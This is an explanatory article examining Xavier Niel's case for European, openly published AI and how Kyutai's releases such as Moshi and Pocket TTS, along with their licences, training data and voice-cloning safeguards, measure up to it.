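# Xavier Niel's public arguments for open-source and open-science AI

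## Who is Xavier Niel, and what does "open" AI mean?

Xavier Niel is a French entrepreneur, the founder and main owner of the iliad group, which sells internet and mobile service in France under the brand Free. Since 2023 he has argued publicly that Europe should build its own AI models, and that the people who build them should publish their research and code. In November 2023 he co-founded and helped fund Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris that publishes its work. Supporters of open AI expect it to spread knowledge and reduce the dominance of a few American companies, while critics point out that nobody can take back a powerful model once strangers have downloaded it.

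Niel's remarks on AI are short and scattered across speeches, interviews and press releases. They are hard to judge without knowing what he owns, and even harder without defining "open", which people in the industry use to mean quite different things.

### A telecoms owner with interests in AI

Niel made his first money as a teenager on Minitel, the French network of home terminals that preceded the web, building and selling services that included adult chat rooms. He founded iliad in 1999, according to Walt's (2025) Fortune profile, *This hacker-turned telecom mogul could be Europe's tech savior*. Iliad's Free brand then undercut the established French operators and signed up millions of customers. Niel took the group private in 2021 and has since owned 96% of it. That stake accounts for most of his fortune, which Walt put at more than $11 billion. Because he owns so much of iliad, its AI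 spending is close to being his personal decision. However, statements in its press releases can be attributed to him only where they carry his name.

Scaleway is the part of iliad that matters most for AI. It rents out computing power and storage from data centres in Europe. Developers need a lot of computing power to train a model, and more to run it for customers afterwards. In February 2025 iliad set aside €3 billion for new AI data centres and open-source AI research in Europe. Telecoms remains the bigger business, though. Le Maistre (2026) reported in *Xavier Niel splashes £4.4bn to become Vodafone's biggest shareholder* that Niel agreed in July 2026 to pay £4.4 billion for 16.21% of the British operator Vodafone, a purchase that still needed approval. The price was about fifty times what iliad gave Kyutai.

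Outside iliad, Niel has spent about fifteen years trying to produce more French technology companies. In 2013 he opened 42, a network of tuition-free coding schools. In 2017 he opened Station F, a €250 million campus for about 1,000 startups a year in a former rail yard in eastern Paris. His venture capital firm, Kima Ventures, makes small early investments in more than 120 founders' companies a year. Its AI holdings include Poolside, H and Hugging Face, whose website is where developers usually publish and download models.

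He was also involved from the start in Mistral AI, the Paris company that has become Europe's largest AI developer. According to Fortune (2025), in the summer of 2022 Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, co-founder of the Niel-backed insurance startup Alan, pitched him a two-page document on the need for an AI non-profit with support from the French state. Samuelian-Werve then joined Arthur Mensch and two engineers from Meta, and they founded a business instead. Niel invested in its first funding round, worth €105 million. SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania* lists Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Rodolphe Saadé, head of the shipping group CMA CGM, among the other individual investors. Niel, Schmidt and Saadé launched Kyutai five months later. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine*, reported that by September 2026 Mistral was raising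 €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. The South Korean company Samsung led that round, and Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française*, asked how French Mistral still was.

Several of these holdings would gain if Europe did what Niel recommends, though in different ways. Scaleway profits from European AI whether the models are open or closed, because developers pay the same rent for its machines either way. In August 2026, iliad claimed 50% growth in its cloud business, but *Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France* (Lellouche, 2026) notes that it declined to give precise figures for Scaleway or Kyutai. Openness helps Scaleway indirectly, since a firm that downloads a model needs somewhere to run it. Mistral benefits when European customers prefer a European supplier, and Hugging Face benefits when developers anywhere publish models. These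 interests are a reason to want support for open European AI from people with less to gain, though they don't refute the argument for it.

Niel's seat on the board of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fits poorly with his European focus. He joined in September 2024, as TikTok confirmed to AFP. The other outside directors represented large investors, whereas Niel reportedly held no shares, according to TechNode's *ByteDance names French telecom billionaire as new board member* (2024). His family office, NJJ Capital, has since invested in TikTok's American business, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*.

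### What a developer can publish

A modern AI model is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers used in them, often billions. The weights start out roughly random. During training, the developer feeds the model batches of examples and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and they fit in a file. Anyone with that file and a short program to run it can use the model on their own machines without asking permission. They can also train it further to change how it behaves, usually for a small fraction of the original cost.

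Besides the weights, developers can release or withhold a paper describing the method and results, the code that runs the model, the more revealing code that trained it, and the training data. With the paper, another team can see what the researchers tried and attempt something similar. With the training code, the data and enough computing power, it could rebuild the model and look for the step that introduced an error. The weights alone do not allow that, but they are what a business wants if it only needs a working model.

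A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has private weights, and outsiders can use it only through its owner's service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. The term "open-source AI" is contested. Companies often apply it to any model with downloadable weights, but the Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024.

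Under that definition, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it. To make these freedoms practical, the developer must also release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data thorough enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share data they can legally pass on, and must list public or purchasable data and explain how to obtain it. For material such as private medical records, a detailed description is enough.

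The exemption has annoyed people who otherwise favour open AI. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argued that training data is a neural network's source code, because developers program the model with it, and that a definition which lets them withhold it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its original data, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. This reply is persuasive about modifying a model but less so about checking one, since a researcher who suspects that a speech model learned to mishear certain accents from certain recordings would want to listen to those recordings.

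Even with the exemption, few well-known models qualify. When volunteers tested the definition, five models passed, including Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Meta's Llama 2 failed, as did Mixtral, from Mistral, the company Niel had helped to fund.

Open science means publishing papers, methods, code and ideally data, so that others can check the work and extend it. It is a way of doing research more than a property of a finished model, so a laboratory can practise it even on an experiment whose weights nobody would want to download. A company that releases excellent weights but publishes very little about how it made them is doing little open science. In practice the categories overlap, roughly as follows.

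| | Weights | Training code | Training data | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Private | Usually private | Usually private | Optional |
| Open-weight model | Public | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Open-source AI (strict sense) | Public, on free terms | Public | Fully described, and shared where the law allows | Not required |
| Open science | Often public | Public | Ideally public | Public |

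A licence sets out what people may do with the files. Suppose a company downloads a speech model, trains it further on call-centre recordings and sells the improved version. Under a permissive licence, such as the widely used Apache 2.0, the company may keep its improvements to itself as long as it preserves the original notices. A copyleft licence would require it to publish its changes on the same terms, so that competitors and the original developer could build on them. The Open Source Initiative accepts both kinds. It takes no position on whether copyright covers weights, and because copyleft licences have traditionally relied on copyright, the requirement to publish changes may be harder to enforce for weights than for code.

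A permissive licence does not make a model open source in the strict sense. Mistral released model weights under Apache 2.0 without the other materials needed to reproduce them. *Open Source AI is a lie, but it doesn't have to be*, by jacobhaimes, uses this example to show how the "open source" label misleads.

### From iliad's plan to Kyutai

The iliad Group (2023) first announced Niel's laboratory on 26 September 2023, as part of a corporate AI plan. The plan included this "excellence lab" in Paris, with Niel as chairman and more than €100 million already invested, and an AI conference. The group had also bought an Nvidia supercomputer, which Scaleway would offer to customers. It had 1,016 H100 chips, at the time among the best available for training models. TelecomTV's *Iliad targets European AI lead with hefty investments* cites media estimates of about €200 million for the whole plan.

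The laboratory's main role would be to help build "artificial general intelligence", a loose term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and to bring it within everyone's reach by publishing its findings. The company also wanted the laboratory to train doctoral students and improve public understanding of AI. In a signed message in the same document, Niel tied the plan to European sovereignty and data protection. iliad promised to publish findings and provide open access to research, which amounts to a promise of open science. It did not mention weights or licences, so it was unclear whether anyone would be able to download a model.

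Seven weeks later, on 17 November, Niel, Saadé and Schmidt presented the laboratory at Station F under the name Kyutai, Japanese for "sphere". In the launch press release, Kyutai (2023) stated that iliad and CMA CGM had each contributed €100 million and that the total was nearly €300 million. That leaves a little under €100 million for Schmidt and any other donors. The release named Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, as a co-founder but gave no figure for its contribution, and Berthelot and Patel (2023), in *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit*, also described his amount as undisclosed. Walt (2025) reports that all three men gave €100 million each, but the press release is the better source, since Walt's figure may just be the round total divided by three.

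Kyutai described the money in 2023 as already invested, but Paquette (2026) wrote in *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* that the founders had promised to invest €300 million by 2027. (The article appeared in l'Informé, a French news site in which Niel is a shareholder.) The sum therefore looks more like a commitment spread over several years than money available at launch. Some of it presumably goes back to iliad, because Scaleway supplies the laboratory's computing. Niel said Scaleway would do so at cost, according to The Decoder's *French AI lab Kyutai secures $330 million*.

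Kyutai is a non-profit, so it has donors instead of shareholders, and at its launch it invited others to donate. It can still earn money, and in the summer of 2026 it opened a commercial subsidiary, Kyutai Transfer, to sell consulting, training and technical help based on its research. A spokeswoman told Paquette that Kyutai would keep publishing all its work, including work done with commercial partners.

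Kyutai began with six researchers, four of whom had worked at Facebook AI Research, Meta's AI laboratory. One of them, Edouard Grave, had co-led the development of Meta's LLaMA language model. Patrick Pérez, previously head of AI at the car-parts maker Valeo, became chief executive. Three outside researchers formed its scientific committee: Yejin Choi of the University of Washington, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Niel has since become a backer of LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, according to Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution*.

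Kyutai has described its mission slightly differently each time. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was prominent in September but missing from the November press release, where Kyutai spoke of large multimodal models (models that handle sound and images as well as text) and "the democratization of AI". Kyutai now says its mission is to build and democratise artificial general intelligence through open science. Its commitment to publish had become more concrete by launch day, when the team promised in a post to share the models, code and technical details of every project with researchers, companies and decision-makers. The team did not mention training data or say which licences they would use.

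## Why does Niel say AI should be European and openly published?

In his keynote at Kyutai's launch in November 2023, Niel said he wanted AI models "created in Europe" and wanted to "have these models open", according to French Tech Journal's *Xavier Niel's Plot To Win AI For France*. These goals are independent, since a French company can keep its weights private, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes weights that anyone can download. Each goal therefore needs its own defence, and Niel has spent far more time defending the European one.

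Niel argues for open publication mostly because it helps research, since others can build on what laboratories publish. He argues for European AI mostly as a way to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. He has said very little about whether people have better reason to trust a model they can inspect, an argument that other advocates of open AI often make.

### Publishing as a way to innovate

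At the launch, Niel complained that big technology companies were becoming less willing to let their researchers publish, TechCrunch reported. His promise that Kyutai's staff would be free to publish was partly a recruiting pitch. Two months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Billionaire Xavier Niel Invests €200 Million in French AI Push* (2023), he had said he hoped to lure back top French engineers who had left for large technology companies, so that they could build rivals to OpenAI's products in France. Researchers build their reputations through papers, and those whose employer keeps everything secret have little work to show when they look for another job. A non-profit that cannot match Silicon Valley's pay can offer the right to publish instead. Kyutai hired people from Google DeepMind and Meta, Fortune (2024) noted, though they may have had other reasons to join.

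The remark also suggests a broader argument, which Niel did not spell out. When a laboratory publishes an experiment, other teams can improve on it or avoid repeating it. If the richest companies stop publishing, everyone else has to rediscover what those companies already know. A laboratory with no product to protect can still do some good by publishing its own work.

His premise about the companies has held up reasonably well. CSPaper's *What DeepMind’s 6-Month Paper Embargo Tells Us About Big Tech’s AI Future*, a post on a forum for researchers, describes a Google DeepMind policy of holding papers back for six months. It compares the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains from reading its rivals' papers and loses by publishing its own, so they all withhold papers even though they would all do better by sharing them. The field slows down as a result. The post is a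 second-hand account of one company's policy, but the incentive it describes applies to any company selling a model.

Engineers at Google and OpenAI can read Kyutai's papers too, and they have far more computing power with which to exploit a good idea. Publishing may well speed up AI research everywhere and help the Americans most, which would be awkward for Niel, who wants Europe to catch up. The best reply is probably that much of the know-how stays with the researchers who did the work. They live in Paris, where they can train students and perhaps found the next company. In a November 2024 talk summarised by École Polytechnique (2024), Niel likewise urged students to start their companies in France, where he said they would find talented staff who cost less than Americans and were less likely to leave.

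In a September 2024 interview with WIRED, Niel compared Kyutai with Linux, the free operating system. Linus Torvalds released the first version in 1991, when he was a student in Helsinki. Programmers around the world have improved it since, and it now runs most of the internet's servers. The comparison is generous to Kyutai, but Linux is an example of a small European project that published its code and outlasted rich competitors who kept theirs secret.

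Linux improves because a programmer who finds a fault can correct a few lines on an ordinary laptop and send the fix to the maintainers, who add it to the version everyone uses. Model weights don't improve this way, because a company that trains a downloaded model on its own recordings ends up with a separate model, and nobody has a reliable way to combine thousands of these into a single better one. The next major version usually takes another long training run, which somebody has to pay for. The comparison with Linux suits Kyutai's papers and code better, since other people can correct and extend those piece by piece.

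Niel thinks AI can be built on a modest budget. "I think we can create big things with a few hundred million euros," he told the Financial Times in November 2024, in an interview that PYMNTS's *Tech Investor Niel* summarises. He said Europe could already make competitive models, but that its success over the next two or three years would depend on how many projects it started and whether the best founders resisted early offers to buy their companies. Mobile Europe's *Tech tycoon Niel says Europe’s AI start-ups must not ‘cash out’* adds that he expected dozens or even hundreds of winners. He believes ideas count for more than budgets. Prakash (2024), in *French tech mogul Xavier Niel warns that Europe will be reduced to*, repeats his remark that however large the sums became, there would always be "two clever kids somewhere in the world" with a new idea and a garage.

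When Niel announced his €200 million AI plan in 2023, Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, pointed out that training a single large language model cost about $100 million. The whole sum "could well be a drop in the ocean", he said, as quoted in Light Reading's *Iliad plots €200M splurge on AI*. Niel's own statement that month was closer to Barringer's view than to the position Niel took later. He said that influence in AI required supercomputers, and that supercomputers required people "to invest massively". Jean de La Rochebrochard, who runs Niel's fund Kima Ventures, told Fortune in January 2025 that Mistral would be "doomed" against richer competitors unless it got by with fewer staff and less computing power. In June 2026 the French government announced €655 million for AI, and Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called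 even that derisory beside the hundreds of billions that Americans were spending.

Whether Niel was right depends on what he meant by "big things". A few hundred million euros can certainly pay for a good laboratory. Eight months after its launch, Kyutai demonstrated a voice assistant called Moshi, and Niel told Fortune that everything the team had shown that day was "best in class worldwide". As a funder of Kyutai, he may have been generous in his assessment, but a small team could at least compete in speech. A general-purpose model that matches the best American ones costs far more. If Niel had such models in mind, his claim looks wrong, and Mistral's attempt to raise €3 billion in 2026 suggests that its managers also thought a few hundred million was too little.

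Openness might make up some of the difference. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, presented open source as a way to beat competitors with more money. A company that starts from published work doesn't have to pay for it again, and outsiders who download its models may find faults or write useful software around them for free. This reasoning would support Niel's claim about cost better than the argument about clever kids does, but in this case Mensch made the connection.

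### Dependence on American and Chinese companies

Niel has talked about dependence more often, and with more feeling, than about research. In a September 2023 interview with AFP, which Verdict quotes, he objected to "algorithms for our children that rely on our American or Chinese friends". He called these friends "fantastic" but said their rules might differ from France's, and he wanted "our algorithms to follow our rules". He also did not want all of France's data to go elsewhere. In a statement that month, he described the plan as a matter of sovereignty and said that protecting data required "platforms located within our borders", according to Digital TV Europe's *Xavier Niel’s Iliad sets out plan to create European AI champion* (2023). Scaleway rents out such platforms.

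A year later, Niel stressed urgency, telling WIRED that Europe risked becoming "the nicest place in the world for museums". He compared AI with internet search, where anyone starting from scratch today "cannot win, because you were not there 25 years ago", as Prakash reports. Two months later, he warned in the Financial Times that if Europe mishandled AI, it would become a small continent, "abandoned for a few generations".

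The analogy works only if early leaders in AI are as hard to displace as Google has been. Google's lead reinforced itself: more users gave it more clicks to learn from, which improved its results and attracted more users, while advertisers paid for the machines. Some of this applies to AI, because a popular chatbot also brings in money and useful data. But Mistral started after ChatGPT came out and still became Europe's largest AI developer. The analogy is also hard to reconcile with Niel's prediction of dozens or hundreds of winners, since search has had roughly one.

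Openness also weakens the comparison with search. Google never published its index of the web, so every challenger had to build its own. A latecomer to AI can start from weights that another developer has published. The more developers publish, the less Europe's late start matters. That would have been a good argument for open AI, but Niel didn't make it. He concluded instead that Europeans should quickly build their own AI. He preferred to leave that work to entrepreneurs, telling Walt in 2025, "Let's stop asking our politicians to do everything."

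Niel's arguments so far support European ownership of AI, but they don't require anyone to publish anything. Laura Chaubard, the president of École Polytechnique, introduced Niel to her students in 2024 as someone who argued that digital sovereignty required Europeans to be able to design and train models themselves. A closed French model would meet that requirement. Its owner could keep European data in European data centres and train the model to follow French rules about what it may tell children. The case for openness therefore has to show a benefit that European ownership can't provide.

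### Renting a model and downloading one

Suppose an insurance company in Lyon rents a closed American model to summarise claims letters. Each letter goes to the supplier's machines to be summarised, and the insurer pays for every use. The supplier can raise the price, retire the version the insurer tested, change how the model handles medical details or close the account.

The American government can also cut off access. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced systems. Anthropic found it impractical to block only foreign nationals on a shared cloud service, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*. If the Lyon insurer had relied on one of those models, its summaries would have stopped through no fault of its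 own or of Anthropic's.

Now suppose the insurer has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, so the letters stay there too. The developer can stop issuing new versions or release them on harsher terms, but even under government pressure it cannot delete the insurer's copy or change how it behaves. In return, the insurer has to buy machines and employ people to maintain them, and its model slowly falls behind the newest ones. If it rents servers from Scaleway instead, Scaleway can cut it off, but the insurer can copy the model to another host and carry on.

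A closed French model would protect the insurer less than an open one it had downloaded. Washington could not simply order the closed model's owner to shut it down, but the owner could still raise prices, go bankrupt or sell the business to an American buyer. Promising French companies sometimes leave. Walt recounts that Hugging Face developed at Niel's own Station F before moving to New York. European ownership protects customers only while it lasts, but the insurer keeps the model it downloaded whatever happens to the company that made it. This is the strongest reason to add openness to Niel's argument about dependence.

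Downloaded weights from any country, however, would protect the insurer from a cut-off, DeepSeek's as well as Mistral's. DeepSeek's might not satisfy Niel, because he wants algorithms that follow European rules and the model would have whatever tendencies its Chinese developers had trained into it. The insurer could retrain the model to remove some of those tendencies, but only if it noticed them. Developing models in Europe gives Europeans more say over how they behave from the start.

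Niel's allies weigh these two benefits differently. Mensch said in February 2026 that the contest in AI was between open and closed systems and had nothing to do with geography, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral CEO Bets on Open-Source and Local AI*. The same month, Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) called on governments, companies and civil society around the world to form a new non-aligned movement for open and resilient AI. Days after Anthropic's shutdown, President Emmanuel Macron used a speech at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, to urge people both to support open source and to prefer European technology, as reported by Lellouche (2026) in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*. Mensch used the same week's attention to promise a new open-weight model for the summer, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« On s’est retrouvés sous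 les projecteurs »*. Niel's own remarks are closer to Macron's position than to Mensch's.

Whichever model the insurer picks will probably run on American chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, made the supercomputer at the centre of Niel's plan for European sovereignty. In 2023 Niel told the Belgian newspaper L'Echo that France did not want AI "based on algorithms or machines located in other countries", as Light Reading reports. Because iliad's machines are near Paris, they meet that standard. But the standard is about where the machines are, and an American government that wanted to hurt European AI could restrict the sale of new ones.

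That threat is slower than the one facing a company that rents its model. Chips already in a French data centre would keep working, and the insurer could go on summarising letters for years. It would hurt those who needed thousands of new chips to train the next model, namely Kyutai, Mistral and Scaleway. Niel accepts that there is a gap in hardware, and told Walt that Europe needed to invest in it as well as end its reliance on American cloud companies. Neither publishing weights nor European ownership of a laboratory closes that gap.

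### Trust

In his Financial Times interview of November 2024, Niel said that "values" such as privacy and transparency set European AI startups apart. That is about as close as he has come in print to saying that people should trust openly published AI more, but he was praising European companies in general, including those that keep their weights private. A company can also be transparent without publishing a model, for example by telling customers what it does with their data. Together with his remark about algorithms that follow "our rules", the interview suggests that he trusts European AI because Europeans make it under European law.

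He may have gone further in a radio interview or a keynote. Radio France's *IA : il faut qu’on s’parle !* (2025) announced a joint interview with him and Mensch on France Inter for 10 February 2025, and ai-PULSE's *Xavier Niel* lists a keynote at Scaleway's conference later that year. But because the two men have appeared together and share an investment, Niel could easily be credited with arguments made by Mensch or the wider open-source movement.

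The open-source movement does make this argument. After a panel at VivaTech in 2025, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty* (2025) presented open-source AI as a way to build technology that reflects democratic principles, and a summary of the post listed trust among the things at stake. Schools, where Niel wants to put AI according to Le Grand Continent's *Pourquoi Xavier Niel ne veut pas être* (2026), offer an example. If the education ministry were choosing a model to help twelve-year-olds with their homework, it could download an open model's weights, test the model on thousands of pupils' questions, let universities repeat the tests, and install the exact version that passed. If it rented a closed model, the supplier might update it the following month, and the ministry would have to rely on the supplier's assurance that the new version was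 as good.

Still, downloading the weights only makes such checks possible, and few schools could carry them out. Nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from billions of numbers, so testers may miss a fault that appears only in unusual conversations, and the weights alone would rarely show where a fault came from. A closed supplier could meet part of the ministry's demand by giving inspectors private access and agreeing by contract not to change the model without notice. Parents would then rely on the inspectors and the contract, whereas with published weights any sufficiently determined parent, journalist or rival company could repeat the tests.

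## Do Kyutai's releases and Niel's investments match what he says?

When Kyutai launched in 2023, its researchers planned to publish their training code and documentation of the training process along with the models, The Decoder reported. Alexandre Défossez, one of the six founding researchers, said they weren't trying to match Mistral's speed because they also wanted to provide "a code base to explain the results". Niel told WIRED in September 2024 that, depending on the licence, anyone who modified Kyutai's work would have to publish the change.

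Moshi, the voice assistant, is the best case for checking these statements because it was Kyutai's first release and the researchers described it at length. They published the model and the method but not the training code, and they said very little about most of the recordings they used.

### How Moshi handles speech

In an ordinary voice assistant, one program transcribes the user's words, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) write in *Moshi* that this design causes delays of several seconds, loses the speaker's tone of voice, and forces people to take strict turns.

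Moshi works on sound directly. A component called Mimi converts audio into numerical codes, at 12.5 sets per second, and back into audio. Moshi predicts the next codes much as a chatbot predicts the next word. It handles the user's voice and its own as parallel streams, so it can take in speech while it is talking. Just before each fragment of speech, it also predicts the matching text, which greatly improved its sentences in the researchers' tests. In practice it responds in about 200 milliseconds, compared with an average of 230 for people in ordinary conversation.

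Kyutai's chief executive, Patrick Pérez, told Paris councillors that eight people had built Moshi in six months, according to the transcript in Ville de Paris' *Audition #20 La recherche sur l'IA a Paris* (2024). A survey, *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), describes Moshi as the first open-source dialogue system of its kind to run in real time. Moshi is good evidence for Niel's claim that a small budget can produce something important.

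### What Kyutai released, and on what terms

Kyutai released Moshi on 18 September 2024, eleven weeks after demonstrating it in Paris.

| Part of the project | What Kyutai published |
|---|---|
| Paper | About 70 pages, free to read |
| Weights of Moshi and Mimi | All, under the CC BY 4.0 licence |
| Code for running the models | All, under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences |
| Code for the original training | Not in the release |
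| Text used in training | Sources named in the paper |
| Audio used in training | Mostly undisclosed |

Kyutai also offers code for fine-tuning, which means training the finished Moshi further on new recordings. A company can use this code to adapt the model to its own customers, but it can't be used to repeat the original training. But the paper gives the number of training steps, the batch sizes and the learning rates for each stage, so a well-funded team could write its own training code.

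The licences are all permissive. CC BY 4.0, which Kyutai applies to the weights, lets anyone alter and sell the model as long as they credit its makers. The MIT licence on Kyutai's *moshi* software package requires little more than keeping the original notice. Nobody who improves Moshi has to publish the improvement. Niel's remark to WIRED was conditional, so it wasn't false, but it describes copyleft licences, and Kyutai did not choose one for Moshi.

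Pérez described the terms more accurately. The day after the release, he told the councillors that the licences were "extremely permissive" and that people could use Moshi for research, products or services. He mentioned that owners of media archives worried about China and the United States profiting from open-source work. His answer was that this is what open source means. By December 2024 Niel had moved closer to this position. He and Kyutai's managers insisted that they would file no patents and would put everything in the public domain, according to Filloux (2024), in *Kyutai, le commando français contre l'IA américaine*. ("Public domain" goes slightly too far, because CC BY still requires credit.)

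The choice of licence matters for Niel's European argument because an American company can improve Moshi without sharing the result with Kyutai. But permissive terms also mean more businesses will use the model, including Niel's own Scaleway, which offers Moshi to its customers as a managed service.

### Seven million hours of audio

Défossez and colleagues disclose much more about the text they used than about the audio. One eighth of the text came from named collections such as Wikipedia and a set of scientific articles, and the rest from ten dated snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They describe Moshi's main audio training set, 7 million hours of recordings, only as "readily available audio content", mostly in English. They do identify a smaller set of 2,000 hours of telephone calls and explain how they generated over 20,000 hours of artificial conversation.

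Niel's answer about training data in the WIRED interview was "Maybe we are not completely respecting all the rules." He didn't say which rules, but he could have meant copyright, the terms of the websites that hosted the recordings, or the privacy of the people speaking. He stopped short of admitting that Kyutai broke any particular law, but he did concede, as one of the laboratory's founders, that he couldn't vouch for how it got its data.

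This is a serious gap in a claim to open science. A podcaster can't find out whether Kyutai used her episodes. Another laboratory that wanted to check the results would have to collect millions of hours of its own recordings, and if its model turned out worse, it wouldn't know whether the method or the recordings were to blame. Moshi is an open-weight model with an unusually informative paper, but it falls short of the strict definition of open-source AI on both training code and data.

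Kyutai may have been vague because a laboratory that lists its recordings gives their owners the evidence they need to sue. This is an inference from Niel's remark, since Kyutai hasn't given this explanation, but the same reason would apply to any developer who trains on material without permission. Getting data legally is slow. Pérez told the councillors he had spent six months talking to media organisations about access to better data and had found them wary, because internet platforms had been taking their business for twenty years.

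Kyutai's later speech model Pocket TTS, a small model from January 2026, came with training code and used 88,000 hours of public recordings, according to Harvey (2026) in *Meet Pocket TTS*. If that is right, Pocket TTS comes much closer to the launch promise than Moshi did.

### Copying voices

At the Moshi demonstration in July 2024, Kyutai's engineers used a few sentences from an interview with Niel to generate a short speech about AI in his voice. Filloux called the copy perfect and saw Niel beaming in the front row. A fraudster could use the same technique to phone an iliad accountant in Niel's voice and ask for a transfer.

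Hervé Jégou, Kyutai's chief science officer, briefly addressed safety at the event. He promised that the laboratory would use indexing and watermarking to identify audio from its models (Bergen, 2024, *French billionaire Xavier Niel is building a ChatGPT competitor*). Indexing keeps a record of everything the model generates, so that investigators can look for a match. Watermarking adds a mark to the sound that people can't hear but software can detect.

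The Moshi paper shows that neither indexing nor watermarking works well once strangers have the weights. Indexing requires access to the machine that generates the audio, so it covers Kyutai's online demo but not a copy on someone's laptop. The researchers also tested an existing watermarking tool, AudioSeal. Its detector gave untouched marked audio an average score of 0.9999, but after the audio passed through Mimi, the score fell to 0.08, about the same as for unmarked audio. Anyone who downloads Mimi can therefore erase the watermark. The researchers also noted that users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could turn off its watermark by disabling one line of code. Publishing such an awkward result was good science, and Kyutai released the weights despite it.

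The paper's other safety tests concern Moshi's behaviour as Kyutai trained it.

- On a benchmark of harmful requests, Moshi's text scored 83 out of 100, against 99 for GPT-4 and 75 for one of Mistral's models.
- It kept its own voice, without drifting towards the other speaker's, in 98.7% of the speech segments.
- An early version, given the first three seconds of the most repeated clip in its training data, almost always recited the rest. It stopped doing so when the researchers removed duplicates from the data.

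These checks are useful against accidents but much less so against deliberate misuse, because someone who sets out to misuse Moshi can retrain it. The researchers acknowledge that further training could override one of their safeguards, the fine-tuning that discouraged recitation.

Kyutai was more cautious with a later speech model, Kyutai TTS (July 2025), which reads text aloud in a voice copied from a ten-second sample. One component turns the sample into a numerical profile of the voice, and the rest of the model uses that profile to generate speech. Kyutai (2025) withheld the first component "to prevent abuse" and supplied hundreds of ready-made voices instead. Kyutai explained elsewhere that it wanted people's voices to be cloned only with their consent. It also asked volunteers to donate recordings, and by February 2026 it had collected 228 verified voices.

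Kyutai, a laboratory devoted to open research, withheld one component because it judged it too easy to misuse. The restriction was narrow and left users with a working model, but it means that Kyutai, at least in 2025, did not think its commitment to openness required it to release everything.

Six months later Kyutai released the same ability in Pocket TTS, which runs on an ordinary laptop and can clone a voice from any audio sample. Users have to log in and review conditions before they download the full model from Hugging Face, but Kyutai also provides a version without cloning. The model's instructions prohibit cloning without "explicit and lawful consent", as well as fraudulent calls and fake news. According to phoonnx, a project that redistributes the weights, they carry the CC BY 4.0 licence. That licence allows any use, so it is unclear how binding the prohibitions are, and fraudsters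 would ignore them anyway.

Kyutai may have concluded that withholding the component achieved little. When it released Kyutai TTS, its comparison included six other systems that could imitate a voice, and one of them scored higher than Kyutai's for similarity in English. Consent remains a problem, though. One project listed on Kyutai's Pocket TTS page lets players of the video game Hogwarts Legacy talk to any named character "with their original voice". Those voices belong to actors, and there is no indication in the listing that anyone asked for their consent.

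### From laboratory to businesses

Kyutai has kept publishing steadily, and its *Blog* lists releases up to July 2026, including live speech translation, a small language model, a tool for people with the neurological disease ALS and a system that transcribes music. Outsiders use the work. Kyutai's *Moshi v0.1 Release* page on Hugging Face showed 148,000 downloads for the main version of Moshi, though such counts also include automated and repeated downloads. Volunteers have rewritten Pocket TTS to run in web browsers, on Apple's chips and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer. Niel's comparison with Linux would predict this kind of outside contribution, which has mostly gone into the code around the model.

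Improving the models has proved harder. Neil Zeghidour, another of Kyutai's founding researchers, said companies had made plenty of commercial use of the technology but "couldn't bring the models to the level of quality they needed". He gave this as a reason for starting Gradium, which sells voice AI, according to Sifted's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt backs voice AI startup Gradium* (2025). He founded it in September 2025 with Défossez, Laurent Mazaré and a former Google engineer, so three of Kyutai's six original researchers were among the founders. Niel, Saadé and Schmidt invested in its $70 million first round, and Kyutai also holds shares.

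Gradium is evidence for Niel's view that published research can lead to new companies in Paris. It also gives him a private stake in work that he funded as a donor. The original models remain free, but their permissive licences let Gradium keep its improvements to itself. Zeghidour said the company would have access to Kyutai's ongoing research. If that access comes before publication, Kyutai is a little less open than it looks, because Gradium has a head start over everyone else who builds on the laboratory's work.

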